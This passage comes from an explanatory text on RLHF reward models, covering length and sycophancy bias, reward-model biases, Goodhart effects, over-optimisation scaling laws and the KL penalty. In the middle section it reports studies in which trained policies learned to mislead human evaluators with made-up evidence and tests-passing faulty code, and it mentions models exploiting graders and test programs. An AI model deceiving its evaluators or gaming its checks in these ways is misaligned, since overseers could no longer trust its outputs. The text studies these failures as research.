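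Replacing human judges with a model doesn't necessarily stop the reward from favoring sycophancy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a language model judged replies by a constitution that explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the reward fitted to its choices still gave sycophancy positive weight.

Longer answers often contain more information, so a reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut for quality. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD uses conversations with automatically generated preferences.

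| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the baseline, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the baseline, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

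The data favored longer responses only modestly, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the models learned from the training pairs. In most pairs, the two responses' scores stayed nearly equal. When a model clearly favored one response, it was usually the longer one, including when the model was wrong. The models seem to have learned much of their scoring from a small set of easy examples.

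In the last row of the table, the team replaced the learned reward with a formula that gave the highest score to responses of a set target length. Policies trained on this formula did about as well as those trained on human or simulated preferences. Language models judged the answers and may favour long ones, but that cannot fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the longest of eight baseline answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, while answers from the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out repetitive padding and so pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

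### Training that misleads evaluators

A policy trained on a reward learned from people might also get better at hiding its mistakes from them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it on either a task-specific reward model, fitted to human judgements of such arguments, or a general one, fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and the researchers rewarded it for passing the two easiest unit tests because people checking programs tended to write a few simple tests.

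The team then hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge programs. The readers had three minutes per answer, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Neither group knew which outputs came from before training and which came from after.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
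| Change in human approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Share of human judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a change of −1.8 points with the general reward. After training, the models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs had fewer helper functions and more complex logic, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the evaluators' errors.

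Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast serious doubt on the question-answering result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They examined the code and found that the training program cut the passages so short that 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received no passage at all. Under those conditions, a policy cannot learn to answer correctly and a reward model cannot detect wrong answers, so training can improve little besides persuasive writing.

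The critics reran the experiment with the general reward, giving both networks the full passages and using a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the learned reward rose with it. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information intentionally, because real evaluators cannot check long documents either.

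The critics did not repeat any of the tests with people or rerun the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. The study by Wen and colleagues is good evidence that a policy can learn to fool people when its reward model cannot check the facts, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF causes this.

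### Biases in newer reward models

Developers now try to remove known biases from their training data, with partial success. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 ranking. To isolate the effect of length, they compared the scores for a wrong answer, a short correct answer and a wordy correct answer to the same school maths problem. An older reward model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had worked to remove that preference, overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

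All five models penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. They also scored plainly stated wrong answers above the same answers with a hedge, which could train a policy to leave out hedges even when its answers may be wrong.

The team then looked at questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models gave that answer the higher score in 24% to 63% of cases. Scores also depended on where the correct option appeared in a list, and correlated weakly with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that formatting, such as the number of paragraphs, can also affect scores.

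Some of these biases are easier to remove than others. Fein and colleagues found directions in a reward model's internal activations that corresponded to length, hedging and position, and subtracted them. This reduced the biases with little loss of accuracy. The method failed for agreement with the user because it also lowered the scores of responses that correctly agreed with the user.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias in a reward model redirects optimisation towards the model's other shortcuts. It cites a study in which two methods of reducing the effect of answer length made reward models less accurate overall. On prompts where people wanted a longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled.

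### Responses unlike the training data

Even with perfect labels, a reward model learns only from the responses people compared. Suppose developers collect 65,000 comparisons, containing 130,000 baseline responses, and the baseline writes some strange kind of response once in a million times. There is an 88% chance that none of the comparisons includes one. In that case, the reward model would still score such a response, but no comparison would show whether the score is right.

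Training can make the strange response common. A policy that always produced it would be ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, from its baseline, close to the 14 nats that Stiennon and colleagues measured for their largest summariser. Reinforcement learning will tend to find the response if its untested score happens to be high.

Liu and colleagues describe this as a change of distribution. A reward model that predicts well on responses from the baseline may not predict well on responses from the trained policy. More data from the baseline may not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that standard RLHF can miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. A network that cannot represent the true reward exactly fits it best where the training responses are common, so the fit can become poor as the policy moves toward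 other responses. Ziegler and colleagues dealt with this by collecting fresh comparisons during training.

### Why accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. This is a reasonable test of whether the model learned to predict labels, but it misses all the problems above except noise and poor fitting, because the held-out labels contain the same biases as the training labels and the responses usually come from the same models as those in the training set.

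High accuracy can also hide a rare but serious error. If a reward model's only mistake were to give its top score to one nonsensical baseline response in a thousand, it would be 99.8% accurate on random pairs of baseline responses. But best-of-1,000 would select nonsense more often than not, as in the earlier example.

A less accurate reward model can produce a better policy. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer responses no longer won more often, and the reward model's accuracy dropped from 70% to 61.9%. But judges preferred the policy trained with this model to the one trained with the more accurate model 57% of the time, and its answers were shorter. Balancing RLCD also reduced accuracy, but there the resulting policy was worse. The team could not have predicted these different outcomes from accuracy alone.

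Harder benchmarks help evaluate reward models, but only to a limited extent. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them written by people and previously unused, and covers areas such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores correlated strongly with results from best-of-n.

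The benchmark was a less reliable guide for reinforcement learning. Even when a reward model scored well, results could get much worse if it and the policy had different base models. A more accurate reward model can also be more prone to a particular bias. The leading model in the RewardBench 2 ranking favored responses that agreed with mistaken users in 31% of the cases that Fein and colleagues tested, compared with 24% for a lower-ranked model that scored 78.4% on the benchmark.

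Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain part of the mismatch. Accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, but the effect of an error on training also depends on the size of the scores and on how often the policy produces each response. In a simplified model, the policy has an adjustable number, called a logit, for each response, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Training changes each logit at the rate

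probability of the response × (its score − the average score).

Suppose the baseline can give three responses, and two reward models both rank them A, C, B:

| Response | Baseline probability | True reward | Score 1 | Rate 1 | Score 2 | Rate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 1 | 1 | +0.051 | 1 | +0.017 |
| B | 60% | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.054 | 0.5 | −0.099 |
| C | 35% | 0 | 0 | +0.004 | 0.9 | +0.082 |

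The two reward models would have the same accuracy on any test based on ranking, since each model's only mistake is ranking C above B. But training with the first model begins by making the best response, A, more likely, while training with the second begins by doing this for the worst response, C.

The first reward model's mistake even speeds up learning. With the true rewards, B's logit would rise at 0.090 and A's at only 0.033, because the policy gives B much more often than A. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre but common response can delay training like this for an arbitrarily long time, so scoring it too low can help.

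They also prove that wrong scores for very improbable responses have little effect over a limited amount of training. This doesn't rule out the danger of strange responses, because the guarantee holds for longer training only if the initial probability of the wrongly scored responses is exponentially smaller.

Shang and colleagues used these results to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. Across three families of language models, the new measures usually predicted the outcome of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

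## Optimising against the reward model and predicting where real gains end

Tests on fixed comparisons predict the outcome of training only loosely, so some researchers have measured it directly by optimising policies to different degrees against the same reward model and recording how the true reward changes. The results are regular enough to fit with short formulas, which estimate how far a policy can move from its baseline before further optimisation lowers the true reward.

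### The curve measured with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarisers against an early version of their reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty so that some policies ended close to the supervised baseline and others far from it. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the ones Reddit users wrote. Labellers' preference for the policies' summaries rose with light optimisation and fell with further optimisation, while the reward model predicted that it would keep rising.

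The policy furthest from the baseline, at about 250 nats, wrote the abusive summary of the gymnastics post. The team's final summariser was 14 nats from the baseline. Summaries had at most 48 tokens, so 250 nats averages at least 5.2 nats per token. A policy would reach that figure by always choosing a token that the baseline picks about once in 180 tries.

The team also ran best-of-n with n up to 2,048, choosing summaries either by a reward model or by ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked sooner with ROUGE, and at a much lower level. Over-optimisation therefore affects hand-written rewards too, and in this case the learned reward could be optimised further before quality fell.

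Measuring a curve like this takes a lot of work, because every point requires a new policy and a new set of human judgements, and the differences between neighbouring points can be small. Gao and colleagues therefore used a gold reward model in place of human judges.

### How far best-of-n moves from the baseline

Best-of-n is easier to study than reinforcement learning because researchers can calculate its distance from the baseline using n alone. The formula ln n − (n − 1)/n comes from looking at ranks instead of scores. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of baseline responses that score below it. A random baseline response is equally likely to have any rank, so its probability density is 1 everywhere. The highest of n ranks is below u only if all n are, which has probability uⁿ, so the density for the selected response is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the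 average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n for the selected response. With n = 1,000, the result is 6.9 − 1.0 = 5.9 nats.

This derivation assumes that the program never draws the same response twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that without this assumption the formula gives only an upper bound. For example, if a baseline gives A and B with probability 0.5 each, and A scores higher, best-of-n returns B only if all n samples are B. Its KL divergence from the baseline cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40 nats at n = 10 and keeps growing as n increases.

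For long texts the error is usually negligible. If the baseline gives no response a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This limit is about 0.002 nats when n is 1,000 and δ is one in a billion. The formula is less reliable for short answers, which a model may repeat many times in a sample.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the response selected from n samples outscores a fresh baseline response at most n/(n + 1) of the time. This limit is 90% for n = 9 and 99.9% for n = 999. Past a few hundred samples, the selected response already outscores nearly all baseline responses, so a larger search can only find rarer responses with still higher scores, and the reward model was trained on few such responses.

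### Two formulas for the true reward

Gao and colleagues worked with GPT-3 models and the varied instructions used to train InstructGPT. They used a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of these reward models, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. They used a KL penalty with PPO in only one experiment.

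The team shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. They measured distance as the square root of the KL divergence:

d = √KL.

The square root is convenient because, in a simple case, it grows in proportion to the improvement in reward. Suppose the rewards of baseline responses follow a normal distribution, and optimisation moves the whole distribution up by m standard deviations without changing its shape. The KL divergence between the old and new distributions is then m²/2, so doubling the improvement quadruples the KL divergence but only doubles d.

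Writing R for the average gold reward, the two formulas are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × ln d).

The coefficient a sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and b sets how quickly further optimisation erodes the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method, so the value of b for best-of-n cannot be compared with the value for reinforcement learning.

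The peak is where the slope of R is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a/(2b), where R = a²/(4b).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b × ln d, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1), where R = b × d.

The following table uses invented coefficients to show how sensitive the peak is to b. In each pair of rows, b falls by a fifth.

| Method | a | b | d at peak | KL at peak, nats | Gold reward at peak |
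|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-n | 1 | 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.40 | 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 0.32 | 8.4 | 70 | 2.7 |

The formulas also give the point where all the gain is gone. With best-of-n, the gold reward returns to 0 at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence. In the table's first row that is 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt, so a developer would probably run out of computing power first. With reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence, and a training run can reach that point by continuing. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

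The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment to n = 60,000, and the gold scores followed the predicted curve. They tested their reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the early part of each run and extrapolating, but they had already seen the later parts when they chose it. This formula cannot be right near the start, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. They kept it because the alternatives either extrapolated much worse or needed an extra coefficient. They found no satisfactory formula for the learned reward.

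A developer with some measurements of the true reward could use the best-of-n formula to forecast the peak. Dividing R by d gives a straight line, a − bd, so two measurements are enough to estimate a and b. Suppose best-of-6 (d ≈ 1) gains 0.75 and best-of-25 (d ≈ 1.5) gains 0.94. The ratios are 0.75 and about 0.63, which give b = 0.25 and a = 1, so the predicted peak is at d = 2, or n of roughly 150. If noise changed the second gain to 0.90, the predicted peak would drop to d = 1.75, or n of roughly 60. A useful forecast therefore needs accurate measurements of the true reward, which developers usually lack.

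The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can look very different. Gao and colleagues print the answers that a 12-million-parameter reward model selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| n | Selected answer, in brief | Learned reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
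| 3,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold reward falls and then recovers, unlike the smooth average. The gold model also scores the pothole above the traditional answer, the sponge, so its scores are not always a good substitute for a person's opinion.

### What moves the peak

With larger reward models, the gold reward peaked higher and after more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same coefficient a for every reward model, while b fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly. Researchers can therefore estimate the peak for a large reward model from experiments with smaller ones.

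Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, but the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. On held-out comparisons, where guessing gives a loss of 0.693, the average loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and produced clearly better gold scores. The team also suspected that two reward models with the same held-out loss would resist optimisation equally well, whatever their size and training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

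Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited the reward model's mistakes sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its learned and gold rewards was nearly the same. This is mildly reassuring for developers who pair a large policy with a small reward model, but two sizes from the GPT-3 family are weak evidence about much larger models.

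**Method of optimisation.** Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak, about ten times as much according to Lambert in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF. Best-of-n only selects from the baseline's outputs, whereas each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy produced by the previous step, and some of those changes are unrelated to the reward. For example, a policy that learned to open every answer with a particular greeting would move away from its baseline without any change in quality.

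Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when optimisation is measured by the learned reward rather than by KL divergence. On that scale, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between learned and gold reward than best-of-n does, but eventually reaches a higher gold reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is useful for comparing runs of one method but not for comparing methods. A KL distance found to be safe with best-of-n is therefore little help in deciding where to stop reinforcement learning.

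Checking the learned reward on new prompts does not reveal the peak either, because an over-optimised policy has improved at earning that reward and scores well on new prompts too. Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones.

### Four ways a measure can fail

The formulas describe the fall in true reward but don't explain it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four effects that can make a measure fail under optimisation.

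**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when the measure is an imperfect indicator of the goal, so choosing the highest value partly selects for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Taller players tend to be better, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation moves into a range where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it usually does. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might score a 5,000-word answer above a 500-word one, though the extra length only wastes the reader's time. *Embedded Agency* describes this effect as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

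In the **causal** case, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure does not change the goal. For example, a policy that learns to write longer answers without adding facts may raise the learned reward but not the quality of its answers.

In the **adversarial** case, the system being optimised actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to do this, and warned that the scaling laws might break down for models that could. Lambert describes more recent reinforcement learning in which models exploit graders and the programs that test their code instead of solving the task, which comes closer to this category.

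Gao and colleagues connect these effects to the coefficients a and b. The learned reward grows roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the difference between its slope and a as the regressional effect. They attribute b mostly to the extremal effect, since b determines whether the gold reward eventually falls. If they are right, a larger reward model helps mainly by behaving better on unfamiliar responses. They did not test this interpretation separately.

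### Why ordinary noise is not enough

The regressional effect makes the learned reward too optimistic, but in its simplest form it cannot make the true reward fall. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus noise, where the two parts are independent and both follow normal distributions. For responses with a given learned reward, the average true reward is then

average true gain = learned gain × V(true) / [V(true) + V(noise)],

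where V is the variance over baseline responses and each gain is measured from the baseline average. The relationship is a straight line because the true and learned rewards are jointly normal. Its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the learned reward. Independent noise adds nothing to the covariance, which is therefore just V(true).

If the noise has one third the variance of the true reward, the slope is 1/(1 + 1/3), so 75% of the apparent gain is real. A response that scores 2 points above average is worth 1.5 more than average, and one that scores 4 points above is worth 3 more. The shortfall doubles from 0.5 to 1, but harder optimisation still produces better responses. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds for non-normal noise that stays within narrow limits. Since their gold rewards did fall, either the noise in their reward models didn't meet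 these assumptions or another of the four effects contributed to the fall.

Changing only the distribution of the errors can make optimisation harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same sum of goal and error, and finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but not negligibly so, the highest scores go with lower true values. *Catastrophic Goodhart* makes a similar distinction between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors for policies with a KL penalty.

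A small calculation shows how rare, large errors have this effect. Let the true reward be normal with a standard deviation of 1, and let the reward model wrongly add 10 points to one response in a thousand, whatever its quality. The selected response has an average true reward of

- 1.5 for best-of-10,
- 2.3 for best-of-100,
- 1.4 for best-of-1,000.

With 1,000 samples, the program selects a response with the false bonus more often than not, and the quality of that response is usually close to average. With an even larger search, quality would slowly recover, because the program could choose the best of many responses with the same bonus. Power-law errors have no upper limit, so a larger search can keep finding responses with bigger errors.

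The distribution of a reward model's errors therefore matters as much as their average size. A model with many small errors that cancel out may withstand heavy optimisation better than one that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong.

### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, meaning that the policy may move at most K nats from its baseline, the true gain grows roughly as

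√min(ln M, K).

The smaller of ln M and K limits the gain. When the budget is small, extra comparisons help little because the policy cannot move far enough to use them. A larger budget also helps little if there are few comparisons, because nobody knows which direction is better.

The formula comes from a simplified model of RLHF. There is a fixed collection of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. The baseline chooses among relevant responses without any information about their rewards, and the developers choose which pairs to compare without it too. Under these conditions, no method can gain more than

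σ × √(2 × min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)]).

The proof treats K and M separately.

**The limit from K.** A general inequality states that if a policy is K nats from its baseline, its average of any quantity f is at most K plus the logarithm of the baseline's average of e^f. Take f to be t times the reward's distance from its mean, for any positive number t. For normal rewards, the inequality becomes

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.

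Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimises the right-hand side and shows that the gain is at most σ√(2K). This bound holds even for a policy chosen with full access to the true rewards.

The number of comparisons, M, limits how much reward any method can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so their expected reward is just the average. At best, a method can pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected value of that maximum is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

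Aouad and colleagues also show that a gain of this general form is achievable. Their method takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair once, which uses at most M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. For each prompt, it draws a random set of about e^K relevant responses from that ranking and chooses the best. This is essentially best-of-n with n = e^K, and it moves the policy at most K nats. When human choices are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, ranking the responses by how often they won works nearly as well once there are enough comparisons.

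The K limit also explains the shape of the earlier best-of-n formula. If the rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the gain cannot exceed √2 × d, which is linear in d. Gao and colleagues' formula starts out linear, then bends below that initial line as the reward model's errors take effect.

### Testing the square-root formula

To test the effect of M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena data, sampled 600 responses to each from a 4-billion-parameter model, and paired the responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons, covering two prompts, to 300,000. For each trained reward model, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

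They then fitted four formulas to these peaks. The table gives each formula's R², the share of the variation it captures, for the smallest reward model with noise-free labels.

| Peak gold reward grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker. A statistical test could not distinguish between them for the smallest reward model, and ln M fitted slightly better when its labels were noisy. For the two larger reward models with noise-free labels, the test favoured √(ln M). Each fit used ten reward models, and the two curves have similar shapes over the range tested.

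The formula still fit well after several changes to the experiment. When the team drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them, R² for √(ln M) stayed between 0.947 and 0.963. The fits were also almost the same when the team replaced best-of-n with a calculation that reweights the sampled responses to approximate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, though they did not train a policy. The gold rewards for four prompts the team examined were visibly skewed, so the formula does not seem to need exactly normal rewards.

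The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt throughout. The measured benefit of a larger M therefore comes partly from covering more topics. Developers who collected more comparisons on the same prompts might see less improvement.

### Choosing a KL budget

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with ln(pM). With a smaller budget, developers leave some improvement unused, and with a larger one they risk over-optimisation. The following table shows the upper limits for an invented p of 1%.

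| Comparisons, M | ln(1 + 2pM), nats | Highest possible gain, in units of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 |

Collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, which for best-of-n means sampling about ten times as many responses per prompt. The gain grows more slowly with each row of the table, rising by 0.8σ from the first row to the second and by about 0.6σ from the third to the fourth.

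These figures can guide how a budget should grow, but they don't determine its size. Nobody knows p for a real language model, since it represents how well a comparison on one prompt carries over to others. The theory also leaves a wide range at realistic dataset sizes. The gain that Aouad and colleagues prove achievable depends on ln(p√(2M)) rather than ln(1 + 2pM). With 100,000 comparisons and p at 1%, those are 1.5 and 7.6 nats. They fitted the height of the peak but not the KL divergence at which it occurred, so their fits do not directly test the recommended budget. Reinforcement learning makes the budget harder to choose because it also uses up KL divergence on changes that do not affect the reward.

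The theory also does not predict a fall in true reward, only that it levels off past the useful budget. The theory's ideal reward model gives each response the average true reward that the comparisons imply, so on average it never overstates the gain. The falls in experiments with trained reward models come from errors that this ideal model does not make. Estimating how much a developer would lose by overshooting the budget still requires something like Gao and colleagues' coefficient b, fitted to measurements of true reward.

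Neither scaling study used human judges, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. Their noisy labels contained only random mistakes. If labellers instead share a preference for confident or agreeable answers, a rule that raises K as M grows would let the policy move further towards those answers.

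## Setting a KL penalty against the supervised baseline

The usual way to hold a policy near its supervised baseline is to subtract a KL penalty from the learned reward during reinforcement learning. Moving away from the baseline then increases the policy's total reward only where the extra learned reward exceeds the penalty.

### The penalised objective and its purposes

For each prompt, training maximises

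J(π) = expected learned reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL penalty subtracts the coefficient β from the expected learned reward for each nat of divergence from the supervised baseline. If β is 0.1, moving from 5 to 6 nats is worthwhile only if it raises the expected learned reward by more than 0.1.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the policy's responses, and it stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid. The third reason applied only to their two style tasks. Labellers judged only style in those tasks, so the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, which made it part of the definition of the task.

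To show what happens without a KL penalty, the team trained a policy directly on the scores of their sentiment classifier. One prompt described a woman's love for a man, another was an argument about clothes, and a third asked whether a man had been on an aircraft that exploded. The policy continued all three with the same words: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The average score of its continuations corresponded to a 99.97% probability of being positive.

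The team also tried replacing the penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. This produced more varied gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly". An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) helps to explain why the bonus was not enough:

−KL(π ‖ π₀) = entropy of π + average of ln π₀(y | x) over the policy's responses.

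The KL penalty contains an entropy bonus, but it also rewards text that is probable under the baseline. Gibberish can have high entropy, but the baseline gives it a very low probability.

The penalty keeps text natural whether or not the reward is correct. In one of the team's runs, a coding error reversed the reward but left the penalty still favouring natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so under the reversed reward the policy quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

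### The optimal policy

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Lambert's textbook derives step by step. Write J as a single sum over responses, leaving out the prompt to save space:

J(π) = Σ π(y) × [ r(y) − β ln( π(y)/π₀(y) ) ].

Since r(y) equals β ln e^(r(y)/β), it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) × ln[ π(y) / ( π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) ) ].

The denominator looks like a policy, but its values do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into one:

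π\*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β).

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and is zero only when π equals π\*. The optimal policy is therefore π\*, in which each response's probability is its baseline probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

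Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

As in the Bradley–Terry model, only the differences between rewards matter. Doubling both β and every reward leaves the optimum unchanged, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Developers therefore cannot safely copy β from a project that used a different reward model.

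Common values of β allow very large changes from the baseline. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a variance of 1 over baseline responses, then used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. When one response scores one point higher than another, a β of 0.1 multiplies its odds relative to the other by e^10, or about 22,000. At 0.03, the factor is about 300 trillion.

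Training may stop well short of this optimum. On the sentiment task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each KL divergence. Their policies earned significantly less than this after 2 million continuations, the number used in their main experiments, although longer training closed most of the gap. In practice, how far a policy moves from the baseline depends on the length of training as well as β.

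### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. B is better than A, while C is a rare, bad response that the reward model scores far too highly.

| Response | Baseline probability | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.399 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 5 | −2 |

The next table gives the optimal policy for four values of β.

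| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Learned reward | True reward | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.600 | 0.399 | 0.001 | 0.404 | 0.397 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.550 | 0.447 | 0.002 | 0.460 | 0.442 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.472 | 0.518 | 0.010 | 0.566 | 0.499 | 0.044 |
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.592 | 0.081 | 0.997 | 0.430 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.115 | 0.861 | 4.42 | −1.61 | 5.6 |

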